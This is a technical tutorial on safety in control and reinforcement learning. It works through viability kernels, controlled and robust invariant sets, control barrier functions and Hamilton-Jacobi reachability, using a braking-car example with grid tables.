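Being in $K$ means only that the system satisfies the constraint now. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the wall is 30 m away, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s every second. A car with maximum braking $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, which here is $400/10 = 40$ m. The car still satisfies the constraint, but no driver can prevent the crash. Even under full braking, it will hit the wall in two seconds at 10 m/s.

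A rule that only forbids entering $F$ at the next step would therefore intervene too late. Massiani and colleagues describe this as a feasibility problem, in which a controller that only has to avoid the failure set at each step may reach a state where no action avoids it.

### Invariant sets and controlled invariant sets

What the car needs is a set of states that it can stay in. A set $\Omega$ is invariant under a policy $\pi$ if the system never leaves it once inside:

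$$s \in \Omega \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \pi(s)) \in \Omega$$

The formula mentions only one step because if one step from anywhere in $\Omega$ leads back into $\Omega$, so does every later step. Continuous time has no next step, so the definition refers to the whole future trajectory. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, call a set positively invariant if no solution that starts inside can leave it in the future. "Positively" means forward in time, so it does not matter where the solution was in the past.

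The policy is safe from every state in an invariant set $\Omega$ only if $\Omega$ also lies inside $K$. Invariance alone is not enough, because the whole state space is invariant, and so is the set of states in which a car is wrecked, if the car stays wrecked.

The definition above is tied to one policy. If the designer has not yet chosen a policy, the useful question is whether a suitable action exists. A set is controlled invariant if

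$$\text{for every } s \in \Omega \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } f(s,a) \in \Omega.$$

When the next state is random, every next state with positive probability must lie in $\Omega$. A safe set is a controlled invariant set that contains no failure state. The states in which the car is parked, with $v = 0$ and $d \ge 0$, form a safe set because a parked car can stay parked. The states with $d \ge v^2/10$ form a much larger safe set. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so a car in this set stays in it until it stops.

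Papers use different terms for these sets. Hao and colleagues, for example, call the constraint set the "safe set", so the doomed car at 30 m would count as safe. They call the set that a policy can stay in "feasible".

### The viability kernel

The viability kernel $\Omega^*$ contains every state from which failure is avoidable for all time:

$$\Omega^* = \{\, s : \text{some policy gives } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ when } s_0 = s \,\}$$

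A largest safe set always exists, although it may be empty, because the union of safe sets is also safe. In each state, the controller can use an action that keeps the system in the original set containing that state. The overlap of two safe sets may not be safe, however. For example, an agent on a narrow beam between two platforms might be unable to stand still but able to step to either side. The beam together with either platform is a safe set, but the two sets overlap only on the beam, which the agent has to leave.

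For the car, the kernel is the set of states with $d \ge v^2/(2b)$. At 20 m/s, its edge is 40 m from the wall, and states closer than that are in $K$ but outside $\Omega^*$.

The kernel depends on what the controller can do. *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Turriff and Broucke) gives an example that amounts to a car with two brake settings. The first setting always brakes at 1 unit, so it can keep any car with $d \ge v^2/2$ from hitting the wall. The second brakes harder when the car is fast and far away, about 3.2 units at distance 1 and speed 1.4, but pushes a slow car towards the wall. A controller that must hold one setting until the car stops can prevent a crash only when $d \ge v^2/2$. If it is allowed to start with the second setting and then switch to the first, it can also stop some faster cars in time, so its kernel is larger.

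The invariance kernel is much stricter than the viability kernel, despite the similar name. *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems* (Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn, 2012) defines it as the largest subset that the system cannot leave whatever the input. For a car with a working accelerator, this set is empty, because a driver who keeps accelerating will hit the wall from any distance. A state belongs to the viability kernel if at least one way of driving from it avoids the wall.

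### Finding the kernel by deleting states

When there are finitely many states, a short algorithm finds the kernel. Start with the constraint set and delete every state from which all actions lead out of it. Some of the remaining states may have relied on the deleted ones, so repeat the check on the smaller set until a round deletes nothing:

$$\Omega_0 = K, \qquad \Omega_{k+1} = \{\, s \in \Omega_k : f(s,a) \in \Omega_k \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

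After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the system can avoid failure for at least $k$ more steps. This is dynamic programming with sets in place of values. *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (Blanchini and Miani, 2008) applies the same backward reasoning to a warehouse. It first finds the stock levels from which the manager can reach the target range in one step, then the levels from which the manager can reach those in one step, and so on back to the start.

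The algorithm can be run by hand on a small version of the car example. Distance $d$ and speed $v$ can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At every step the driver picks a new speed $v'$ that differs from $v$ by at most 1, and the car moves to distance $d - v'$. It fails if the distance drops below 0, so all 16 states satisfy the constraint at the start.

Round one deletes $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, where the first number is the distance. From $(1,3)$, for instance, the lowest possible new speed is 2, which takes the car to distance −1. The state $(2,3)$ survives this round, because braking to speed 2 leads to $(0,2)$, and that is not a failure. But round one has just deleted $(0,2)$, so round two deletes $(2,3)$. Round three finds nothing to delete, and the algorithm stops with 12 states, which are exactly those with

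$$d \ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The formula gives the stopping distance on the grid. A car that brakes from speed $v$ moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to 0, for a total of $v(v-1)/2$ cells.

The algorithm returns the kernel, which is the largest safe set. The returned set is safe because every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside. It is the largest because the algorithm never deletes a state that belongs to a safe set. Each such state has an action that leads back into its safe set, so it passes the check as long as that whole set is still there. The algorithm stops because there are finitely many states and every round before the last removes at least one.

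### Safe actions, and the states where none exist

Once the kernel is known, avoiding failure for all time comes down to a check on one step. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defines the safe actions in a kernel state as those that cannot lead out of the kernel:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : s' \in \Omega^* \text{ whenever } p(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \,\}$$

For the grid car, these are the new speeds that are safe in each state:

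| | $v=0$ | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=3$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| $d=2$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | none (round 2) |
| $d=1$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | none (round 1) |
| $d=0$ | 0 | 0 | none (round 1) | none (round 1) |

At $(3,1)$ every action is safe. At $(2,1)$ speeding up is unsafe because it takes the car to $(0,2)$. The car does not crash at that step, but it will crash at the next one whatever the driver does.

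A policy that picks only safe actions stays in the kernel forever, whatever its other objectives. The paper also proves that a policy with any chance of picking another action in a kernel state has a positive probability of failing from that state. For the can-collecting robot, the policy with the highest return is unsafe. Both charge levels are in the kernel, since the robot can always recharge when its charge is low, but this policy searches on low charge, which is not a safe action.

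No policy is safe for all time from a state outside the kernel. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves this by contradiction. Suppose some policy were certain to avoid failure from a state $s$ outside $\Omega^*$. Let $R$ be the set of all states from which this policy is certain to avoid failure. From any state in $R$, the policy can only reach states in $R$, because otherwise there would be some chance of a later failure. So $R$ is controlled invariant and contains no failure state. The union of $R$ and $\Omega^*$ is then a safe set larger than $\Omega^*$, since it includes $s$. This is impossible because $\Omega^*$ is the largest safe set.

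The paper states this for policies that depend only on the current state. Memory would not help on a finite grid, because the same argument applies if $R$ contains every state from which some policy, with or without memory, is certain to avoid failure.

In a deterministic system, leaving the kernel means certain failure within finite time. With randomness, it means only that the probability of failure is above zero, and that probability may be tiny. Suppose the grid car's brakes have a one in a thousand chance of doing nothing at each step, independently of earlier steps. A car at $(3,1)$ that keeps braking crashes only if the brakes fail four times in a row, a chance of one in a trillion. Yet the kernel now excludes $(3,1)$ and every other state with a moving car, leaving only the states where the car is parked. A designer who finds this too strict can either put a limit on how badly the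 brakes may perform or accept safety with high probability.

### Smaller sets and weaker policies

Removing states from a safe set can leave a set that the system cannot stay inside. Suppose an engineer wants the grid car to keep at least one cell between itself and the wall, and so removes the states with $d = 0$ from the kernel. Ten states remain, including $(1,2)$. The only safe action at $(1,2)$ is to brake to speed 1, which takes the car to $(0,1)$, one of the removed states. No policy therefore makes the remaining set invariant.

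The engineer has to run the deletion algorithm again, with $d \ge 1$ as the new constraint. The algorithm deletes $(1,2)$ and then $(3,3)$, which relied on $(1,2)$, and leaves eight states. To keep an extra cell of clearance at the wall, the driver therefore has to brake earlier at every speed above 1.

One particular policy may also keep fewer states safe than the kernel contains. Hao and colleagues define the feasible set of a policy $\pi$ as the states from which that policy satisfies the constraints for all time:

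$$\Omega^\pi = \{\, s : s_t \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ when } s_0 = s \text{ and } \pi \text{ chooses the actions} \,\}$$

With a random policy, this must hold with probability 1. Suppose the grid car's driver keeps the current speed and brakes only when keeping it would hit the wall at the next step. From $(3,3)$, the car rolls to $(0,3)$, brakes, and crashes. From $(2,2)$, it rolls to $(0,2)$ and also crashes. At $(1,2)$, one cell closer to the wall and at the same speed, the driver brakes immediately and stops in time. This policy avoids a crash from 10 of the 12 kernel states, and the two exceptions, $(3,3)$ and $(2,2)$, are not the states closest to the wall.

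A crash in testing may happen because no policy could have avoided it from the starting state, or because the trained policy handled that state badly. In simulation, one can sometimes tell which. Hao and colleagues trained five algorithms on an emergency-braking task with distance and speed as the state. They also found the true boundary between states where a crash can be avoided and states where it can't, by simulating maximum braking from a dense grid of states. They then tested each trained policy from the same 15 starting states. Two of the algorithms, their own and an older one called CPO, produced policies that stopped in time from all 15. The policies from the other three each failed from at least one, even though the two successful policies show that stopping was possible from every start.

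The method also learns a function that should be zero exactly on the policy's feasible set. The learned region's boundary was close to the true one over most of the state space, but the errors were larger in states the agent had rarely explored. This is a good result for a learned estimate, but a safety guarantee would have to cover those states too.

### Disturbances and robust invariance

On a wet road, the same car may brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, and its stopping distance from 20 m/s rises to $400/8 = 50$ m. If the driver does not know how wet the road is, the lost braking is a disturbance of between 0 and 1 m/s².

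A set is robustly controlled invariant if

$$\text{for every } s \in \Omega \text{ there is an } a \text{ such that, for every } w \in W, \; f(s,a,w) \in \Omega.$$

The largest such set inside $K$ is the robust counterpart of the kernel. At 20 m/s, a car less than 40 m from the wall will crash on any road, while a car more than 50 m away can always stop. Between those distances, the outcome depends on how wet the road is. From 45 m, the car stops in time on a dry surface but hits the wall at about 6 m/s if the surface is as wet as the limit allows. The robust set excludes all cars in this range because a guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

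Li and colleagues show that the robust invariant set of any one policy lies inside the maximal robust invariant set, which lies inside the constraint set $K$. If the state is in $K$ but outside the maximal set, then under any policy some sequence of permitted disturbances will cause a violation. Their method therefore has the agent pursue reward by safe actions while it is inside the maximal set, and try to make the violation as small as possible when it is outside. For the car at 30 m, that means hitting the wall at 10 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

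In the definition, the controller picks $a$ first, and that action has to work for every $w$ that may follow. Blanchini and Miani use the warehouse to show how much depends on what the controller knows when it picks $a$. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the amount ordered, minus the demand. Demand is between 1 and 3 units a day, orders are between 0 and 4 units, and the stock should stay between 0 and 4.

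A manager who checks the stock every day can order enough to bring it up to 4, and after the day's demand it will be between 1 and 3. This works for any number of days, so the range from 0 to 4 is robustly controlled invariant. If the manager has to fix all the orders in advance, each day adds 2 units of uncertainty about the stock. By the third day the possible levels span 6 units, and no schedule can keep them all in a range 4 units wide. A manager who learns the demand before ordering can even hold the stock at one exact level. The guarantee therefore depends on what the manager knows when choosing the orders, as well as on the physical system.

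Disturbances can also be too large for any guarantee. If demand could be anything from 0 to 5, the possible stock levels after one day would span 5 units whatever the manager ordered. No stock level would be safe, so the robust kernel would be empty.

### Where the definitions come from

Nagumo (1942), in *Über die Lage der Integralkurven gewöhnlicher Differentialgleichungen*, gave the first necessary and sufficient condition for a closed set to be invariant under a differential equation. Roughly, the motion must never point outwards at the set's edge. Ghorbal and Sogokon note that many mathematicians later found the same result independently. They add that the original theorem was slightly more general, because it allowed an equation to have several solutions from the same starting point and required only that one of them stay in the set. This is close to controlled invariance, where a system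 with a choice of actions has several possible futures and only one of them needs to stay inside.

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his co-workers developed viability theory around that case from 1976 onwards. They were thinking of systems such as economies and ecosystems, which may not be maximising anything but have to stay within limits to survive. The theory is still used for such systems, and one of Turriff and Broucke's examples is managing a fishery.

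Control engineers arrived at similar sets in a different way. Blanchini and Miani trace much of their material to work on dynamic games in the early 1970s. They write that engineers later abandoned these methods because the computers of the time could not handle them, and that faster machines were a reason to return to them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* still cites Franco Blanchini's earlier survey, "Set invariance in control" (1999), for its notion of invariance. Computer scientists use a similar idea, the inductive invariant, which is a property that every step of a program preserves and that can therefore be used to prove that the program never reaches a bad state.

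### Safety is not stability

Much of control theory is about stability, which roughly means that a system that starts near a target stays near it. Asymptotic stability, the stronger and more commonly desired form, means that the system also converges to the target. Safety doesn't require either form. A population that doubles every year is unstable, but it never becomes negative, so the set of nonnegative sizes is invariant. Blanchini and Miani use such "positive systems" to show that invariance alone implies nothing about stability.

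Stability does not imply safety either. Suppose a controller pulls a car towards a parking spot 1 m from the wall, as a spring with a weak damper would. With a damping ratio of 0.3, the car overshoots the spot by about 37% of its initial distance from it, then oscillates with shrinking swings until it comes to rest. If we ignore the wall, the spot is asymptotically stable and every trajectory converges to it. But a car released from rest 10 m from the wall starts 9 m from the spot and would overshoot by 3.3 m, so it hits the wall.

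A stability proof can also supply a safe set, though often a smaller one than necessary. Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the system moves. If the energy can only fall, the states below a given energy level form an invariant set. For the parking car, the largest such set that does not reach the wall covers releases from rest up to 2 m away. The car is also safe when released from up to about 3.7 m, but the set excludes these extra cases because the argument leaves out how much energy the damper removes on the way to the wall.

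### What the definition takes as given

The kernel depends on a failure set that someone has to specify, and it excludes only the failures in that set. The braking car's kernel contains states in which the car runs over a pedestrian, because the margin $g(d,v) = d$ measures only the distance to the wall. If the designer of the gridworld leaves the broken vase out of the failure set, the kernel will be correct for that set but will include states in which the robot breaks the vase. Specifying a failure set is easier than designing a reward in one respect, since the designer does not need to weigh a crash against a good trip. But the definition does not distinguish degrees of failure, so touching the wall at walking pace counts the same as hitting it at 20 m/s.

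The state must contain everything that affects whether failure is avoidable. If the brakes respond one second late, a car at 20 m/s travels another 20 m before it begins to slow down, and its kernel starts at 60 m instead of 40. During that second, the state must also include whether the driver has already pressed the pedal, because of two cars at the same distance and speed, one may be able to stop in time when the other cannot. Adding information to the state can also enlarge the kernel. If a sensor reliably shows that the road is dry and will stay dry, a car at 45 m is safe, and the controller does not have to assume a wet road.

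The designer has to know how large the disturbances can be. If the assumed limit is too wide, the guarantee is useless: when the brakes might not work at all, the only safe states are those in which the car is already stopped. The guarantee is false if real disturbances exceed the limit. For example, a car that relies on at least 4 m/s² of braking may approach a wall at 20 m/s until it is 50 m away. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 100 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 14 m/s even though it stayed within the calculated safe set until it began to brake.

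## How to prove that a set is never left, and how to find the largest one

The deletion algorithm finds the viability kernel of the grid car because that car has only 16 states. A real car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so checking states one at a time would never finish. Instead, a designer can propose a set and prove that the system can stay inside it by checking the direction of motion at its edge. To find the largest safe set, the designer has to calculate for every state how close to failure the system must come.

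### Nagumo's condition

In continuous time a system's path has no gaps, so the system can only leave a set by crossing its boundary. Let $h$ be a function that is nonnegative exactly on the set $\Omega$ and zero on its boundary. Under a fixed policy the state moves according to $ds/dt = f(s)$, and $h$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial s}\, f(s).$$

Nagumo's condition for $\Omega$ to be invariant is

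$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge 0 \quad \text{at every state where } h(s) = 0.$$

A system never leaves a set if and only if its motion at every point on the boundary points inwards or along the edge. Checking the boundary is therefore enough to prove that every trajectory starting in the set stays there for all future time.

The result depends on assumptions about $h$ and $f$. For example, let $\Omega$ be the numbers $x \le 0$, described by $h = -x^3$, and let $x$ increase at a steady rate of 1. Then $dh/dt = -3x^2$, which is zero at the boundary, so the condition seems to hold, but $x$ still passes through zero and leaves $\Omega$. This happens because the slope of $h$ is zero at the boundary, which makes $dh/dt$ zero there whichever way $x$ moves. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, therefore require the gradient of $h$ to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary. With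 $h = -x$, the same system has $dh/dt = -1$ and correctly fails the test.

Now let $x$ change at the rate $2\sqrt{|x|}$. At $x = 0$ the rate is zero, so the motion doesn't point outwards, and the system can stay at zero forever. But $x = t^2$ also solves the equation, and it leaves the set at once. Nagumo's original theorem requires only a continuous $f$ and a closed set (one that includes its boundary), but it guarantees only that at least one solution stays inside. A later theorem in the same paper, now available in English as *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024), guarantees that every solution stays inside. It requires that the motion at a point outside the set differ from the motion at the nearest point in the set by at most a constant times the distance between them. The square root violates this because, close enough to zero,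 it is larger than any fixed multiple of $x$. Modern statements usually make the simpler and stronger assumption that $f$ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that the motion at any two nearby states differs by at most a constant times the distance between them.

Many safe sets also have corners, because several requirements apply at once, each with its own $h_i$. *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives the condition for such sets, which applies at each boundary state to every $h_i$ that is zero there.

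In the 2000s, engineers verifying systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches developed a similar tool, the barrier certificate. Ames and colleagues describe it as a function $B$ that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and never increasing as the system moves. A system that starts with $B \le 0$ can therefore never reach an unsafe state. Engineers can check a certificate without simulating any trajectories, but finding one may be hard, and a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

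### Barrier functions

When the designer still has to choose the policy, the boundary condition requires at least one available action at each boundary state to give $dh/dt \ge 0$. This condition is awkward to use in a controller. A car at 20 m/s whose controller acts fifty times a second travels 40 cm between decisions, so it will almost never be exactly on the boundary when the controller decides.

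One could require $dh/dt \ge 0$ everywhere in the set, but then the system could never move any closer to the boundary than it already is. Ames and colleagues use a weaker condition. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, for every state $s$, some available action $a$ gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial s}\, f(s,a) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, measured per second. (They also allow other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\alpha h$.) Deep inside the set, $h$ is large and the system may approach the boundary quickly. As $h$ shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at $h = 0$ the inequality is Nagumo's condition.

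A comparison shows why $h$ then stays nonnegative. Let $y$ start at the same value as $h$ and shrink at exactly the permitted rate, $dy/dt = -\alpha y$. Then $y(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. To see that $h$ never falls below $y$, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big( e^{\alpha t} h \Big) = e^{\alpha t} \Big( \frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \Big) \ge 0$$

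The product never drops below its starting value $h(0)$, and therefore

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-\alpha t} \ge 0.$$

The last part of Nagumo's paper already contains a more general theorem of this type, which proves that a system with many variables stays in a set by comparing the system with a single equation.

The condition is not very restrictive. Ames and colleagues report that if some control law makes a closed and bounded set invariant, and the gradient of $h$ is nonzero on the set's boundary, then $h$ satisfies the condition on that set for some increasing function. If the condition also holds outside the set, a system pushed out by a disturbance will move back toward the set. For example, starting at $h(0) = -2$ gives $h(t) \ge -2e^{-\alpha t}$.

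### The car as a worked example

Let $u$ be the car's braking in m/s², with negative values for accelerating, and let $b = 5$ be the most that the brakes can deliver. The distance to the wall changes at the rate $-v$ and the speed at the rate $-u$. A natural barrier function is the distance that would remain if the driver braked fully from now on:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{b}\,u$$

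Substituting this into the condition $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$ and solving for $u$ gives, for a moving car,

$$u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, $h = 60 - 40 = 20$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the required braking is $5\,(1 - 0.5 \times 20/20) = 2.5$ m/s², half of what the brakes can do. The same speed at other distances gives:

| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Required braking |
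|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | −2.5 m/s² (the car may still accelerate) |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 | 4.4 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

Changing $\alpha$ leaves the edge of the safe set at 40 m but affects how early the car has to slow down. With $\alpha = 2$, a car at this speed has to start braking at 50 m instead of 80 m. The stricter rule $dh/dt \ge 0$ would require $u \ge 5$ at every distance, so a moving car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall.

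Inside the set $h$ is nonnegative, so the required braking never exceeds $b$. This step of the proof depends on the brakes being able to deliver $b$. Suppose the designer believes the car can brake at 8 m/s² and uses $h = d - v^2/16$. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the car is certain to crash, but it has $h = 5$ and appears safe. The formula requires braking of 7 m/s², and the brakes can deliver only 5. No available action satisfies the condition, so this $h$ is not a control barrier function for this car.

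### Why the distance alone is not enough

It would be simpler to use the margin itself, $h = d$. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain $u$. The condition becomes

$$-v \ge -\alpha d, \quad \text{or} \quad v \le \alpha d,$$

and at any given moment this is either true or false whatever the driver does. At 20 m/s and 30 m with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is false, and pressing the brake does not make it true at that moment. The brake changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so $u$ appears in the second derivative of $d$. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints on robots have this problem, because a constraint usually concerns position while motors produce force.

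Their remedy is to apply the condition twice. First define a new function from the old one, $h_1 = dh/dt + p\,h = -v + p\,d$, with $p$ a positive constant. Then require $dh_1/dt \ge -p\,h_1$, which does contain the brake:

$$u \ge 2pv - p^2 d$$

A car that starts with both $d \ge 0$ and $h_1 \ge 0$ and obeys this rule never hits the wall. With $p = 0.5$, a car moving at 20 m/s, 60 m from the wall, has to brake at 5 m/s², which is just possible. At the same speed and 40 m from the wall, the car still meets both conditions, with $h_1 = 0$, but the rule requires 10 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Wherever $h_1 = 0$, $v = pd$ and the required braking is $pv$, so for any $p$ there is a speed above which the brakes are too weak.

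Proofs of this kind would be easy if actuators had no limits. *Adaptation for Validation of a Consolidated Control Barrier Function based Control Synthesis* (2022) notes that with unlimited control authority and a single constraint, the action only needs to have some effect on $dh/dt$ throughout the set. Real actuators have limits, so the designer usually has to shrink the set. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) does this by constructing a sequence of further sets and keeping only the states that belong to all of them.

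Another construction starts from an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve. Ames and colleagues define $h(s)$ as the smallest margin the system would reach if it started the manoeuvre in state $s$ and continued it indefinitely. For the car under full braking, the smallest distance to the wall is $d - v^2/(2b)$, the same function that worked above. The resulting set is safe, but it depends on the manoeuvre: a set built from braking alone leaves out any states where swerving would save the car but braking would not.

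### The condition in discrete time

For a controller that acts in steps, the condition limits how much of $h$ the system may use up in one step:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction per step. Repeating the inequality gives $h(s_t) \ge (1-\alpha)^t\, h(s_0) \ge 0$. This uses no calculus and no assumption about slopes. At $\alpha = 1$ the condition only requires the next state to be in the set, as in the definition of a controlled invariant set.

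For the grid car, take $h = d - v(v-1)/2$. At $(3,1)$, where the distance is 3 and the speed is 1, $h$ is 3. Stopping keeps $h$ at 3, holding the speed reduces it to 2, and speeding up reduces it to 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the driver may do any of these. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the next value of $h$ must be at least 1.5, which rules out speeding up. The driver always has an allowed action, because braking by one unit leaves $h$ unchanged.

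The continuous proof doesn't apply to a computer that uses the continuous formula but updates the brakes only at intervals. If the car at 60 m holds its braking at 2.5 m/s² for one second, it ends up at 41.25 m, moving at 17.5 m/s. Its $h$ is then 10.6, below the proof's lower bound of 12.1. If it holds the same braking for four seconds in total, it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

### Scoring a trajectory by its worst moment

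A barrier function proves that one particular set is safe, but somebody has to supply the function. Reachability analysis calculates one, and with it the largest safe set. It gives each trajectory a single score, the smallest margin $g$ that occurs anywhere along it. The safety value of a state is the best score that any policy can achieve from there:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; g(s_t) \quad \text{with } s_0 = s$$

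If $V(s) \ge 0$, some policy keeps the margin nonnegative forever, so $s$ is in the viability kernel. If $V(s) < 0$, every policy lets the margin go negative, and $|V(s)|$ measures how far below zero it falls under the best policy.

The value obeys a Bellman equation. The worst moment of a trajectory is either now or later, so its score is the smaller of the present margin and the score of the rest. Choosing the best action gives

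$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. With disturbances, $\max_a \min_w V(f(s,a,w))$ replaces the second term, so that the action has to work against the worst disturbance. Li and colleagues point out that early reinforcement learning versions of this method left disturbances out, so a disturbance could push a system out of the sets they computed.

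For the grid car, let $g = d$ and let the calculation continue past the wall, so that a distance of −2 means two cells into it. From $(3,3)$ the best policy is to brake, which takes the car through distances 1, 0 and 0. The smallest is 0, so $V(3,3) = 0$ and the car just stops in time. From $(2,3)$ the same braking leads to 0, −1 and −1, so $V(2,3) = -1$. These are all the values:

| | $v=0$ | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ |
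|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=3$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| $d=2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| $d=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| $d=0$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The 12 states with nonnegative values are the ones the deletion algorithm did not delete. The eight states with a value of at least 1 are the ones that remained when the engineer wanted one clear cell in front of the wall.

A computer finds the values by starting from $V = g$ and applying the equation repeatedly. The estimate for $(2,3)$ goes from 2 to 0 to −1 and then stays there. It becomes negative in round two, the same round in which the algorithm deleted that state.

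In continuous time the equation becomes

$$0 = \min\Big\{\, g(s) - V(s),\; \max_a \frac{\partial V}{\partial s}\, f(s,a) \,\Big\}.$$

Either the worst moment is now and $V = g$, or the best action keeps $V$ constant. This condition is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and engineers call the method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For the braking car, the solution is $V = d - v^2/(2b)$, which equals the barrier function because the best possible manoeuvre is full braking.

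### Sum against minimum

The two kinds of value function look alike when written one above the other:

$$V_{\text{sum}}(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V_{\text{sum}}(s') \,\big]$$

$$V_{\text{min}}(s) = \min\big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V_{\text{min}}(s') \,\big\}$$

In the first, a large reward now makes up for a low value later, whereas in the second, a large margin now changes nothing if the value later is lower. Suppose one car keeps 10 m from every obstacle for 99 steps and is 1 m inside an obstacle at one step, while another keeps 2 m away for all 100 steps. If the reward at each step is the margin, the undiscounted totals are 989 for the first car and 200 for the second, but their smallest margins are −1 and 2. The car that crashed has the higher total, and adding more safe steps to both trips only increases its lead.

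Taking the minimum also removes the need to tune a penalty. In the delivery example, the right penalty depended on how often the shortcut caused a crash. Here only the sign of $g$ matters for safety, so multiplying $g$ by ten multiplies $V$ by ten but leaves the safe set unchanged.

A sum can identify unsafe states if nothing in it can offset a failure. The discounted risk of Massiani and colleagues, for example, counts only visits to failure states. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a running cost and proves that its total is negative exactly for the states from which the system can reach a given target set. The problem with an ordinary return is therefore more that it puts gains and failures on one scale than that it adds them up.

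The minimum rewards only staying away from danger, so a car can maximise $V_{\min}$ without ever delivering a parcel. It also doesn't distinguish one crash from a hundred equally bad ones. Designers who want useful behaviour need a reward as well. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines reward and safety in a single value function that accumulates reward but can't rise above a cap set by the safety value.

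If the next state is random and the equation uses the average of $V(s')$ over the possible next states, a likely good outcome offsets an unlikely crash, much as in a return. Ganai, Gao and Herbert write in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the resulting value isn't useful for hard constraints. The guarantee holds only if the equation uses the worst next state that has any chance of occurring.

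### Discounting, and why it makes the value learnable

The equation for $V_{\min}$ has many wrong solutions. Suppose the estimate for every state of the grid car is −10. The update takes the smaller of $g$ and −10, so every estimate stays at −10, even for a parked car three cells from the wall. Starting from $V = g$ avoids this, but a neural network starts from more or less arbitrary estimates, and its errors during training would cause the same problem again.

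Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discounted version:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\Big\}$$

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts.

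The update is now a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. If two sets differ by at most $\delta$ at every state, so do their maxima over actions, and taking the minimum of each with the same $g$ cannot widen the gap. Multiplying by $\gamma$ then shrinks the gap to at most $\gamma\delta$. So there is exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting estimates. The parked car's true value is 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its estimate rises from −10 to −8.7, then to −7.5, and is within 0.07 of 3 after fifty updates.

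This lets an agent learn the safety value with Q-learning. For a system without randomness, the update keeps its form and only the target is new:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[ (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{ g(s),\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \big\} - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

Discounting makes the answer inexact, and the error can make an unsafe state look safe. For the doomed state $(2,3)$, the discounted value is $2(1-\gamma) - \gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is −0.61, which has the correct sign, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ it is +0.75, so the state appears safe. The sign changes at about $\gamma = 0.73$.

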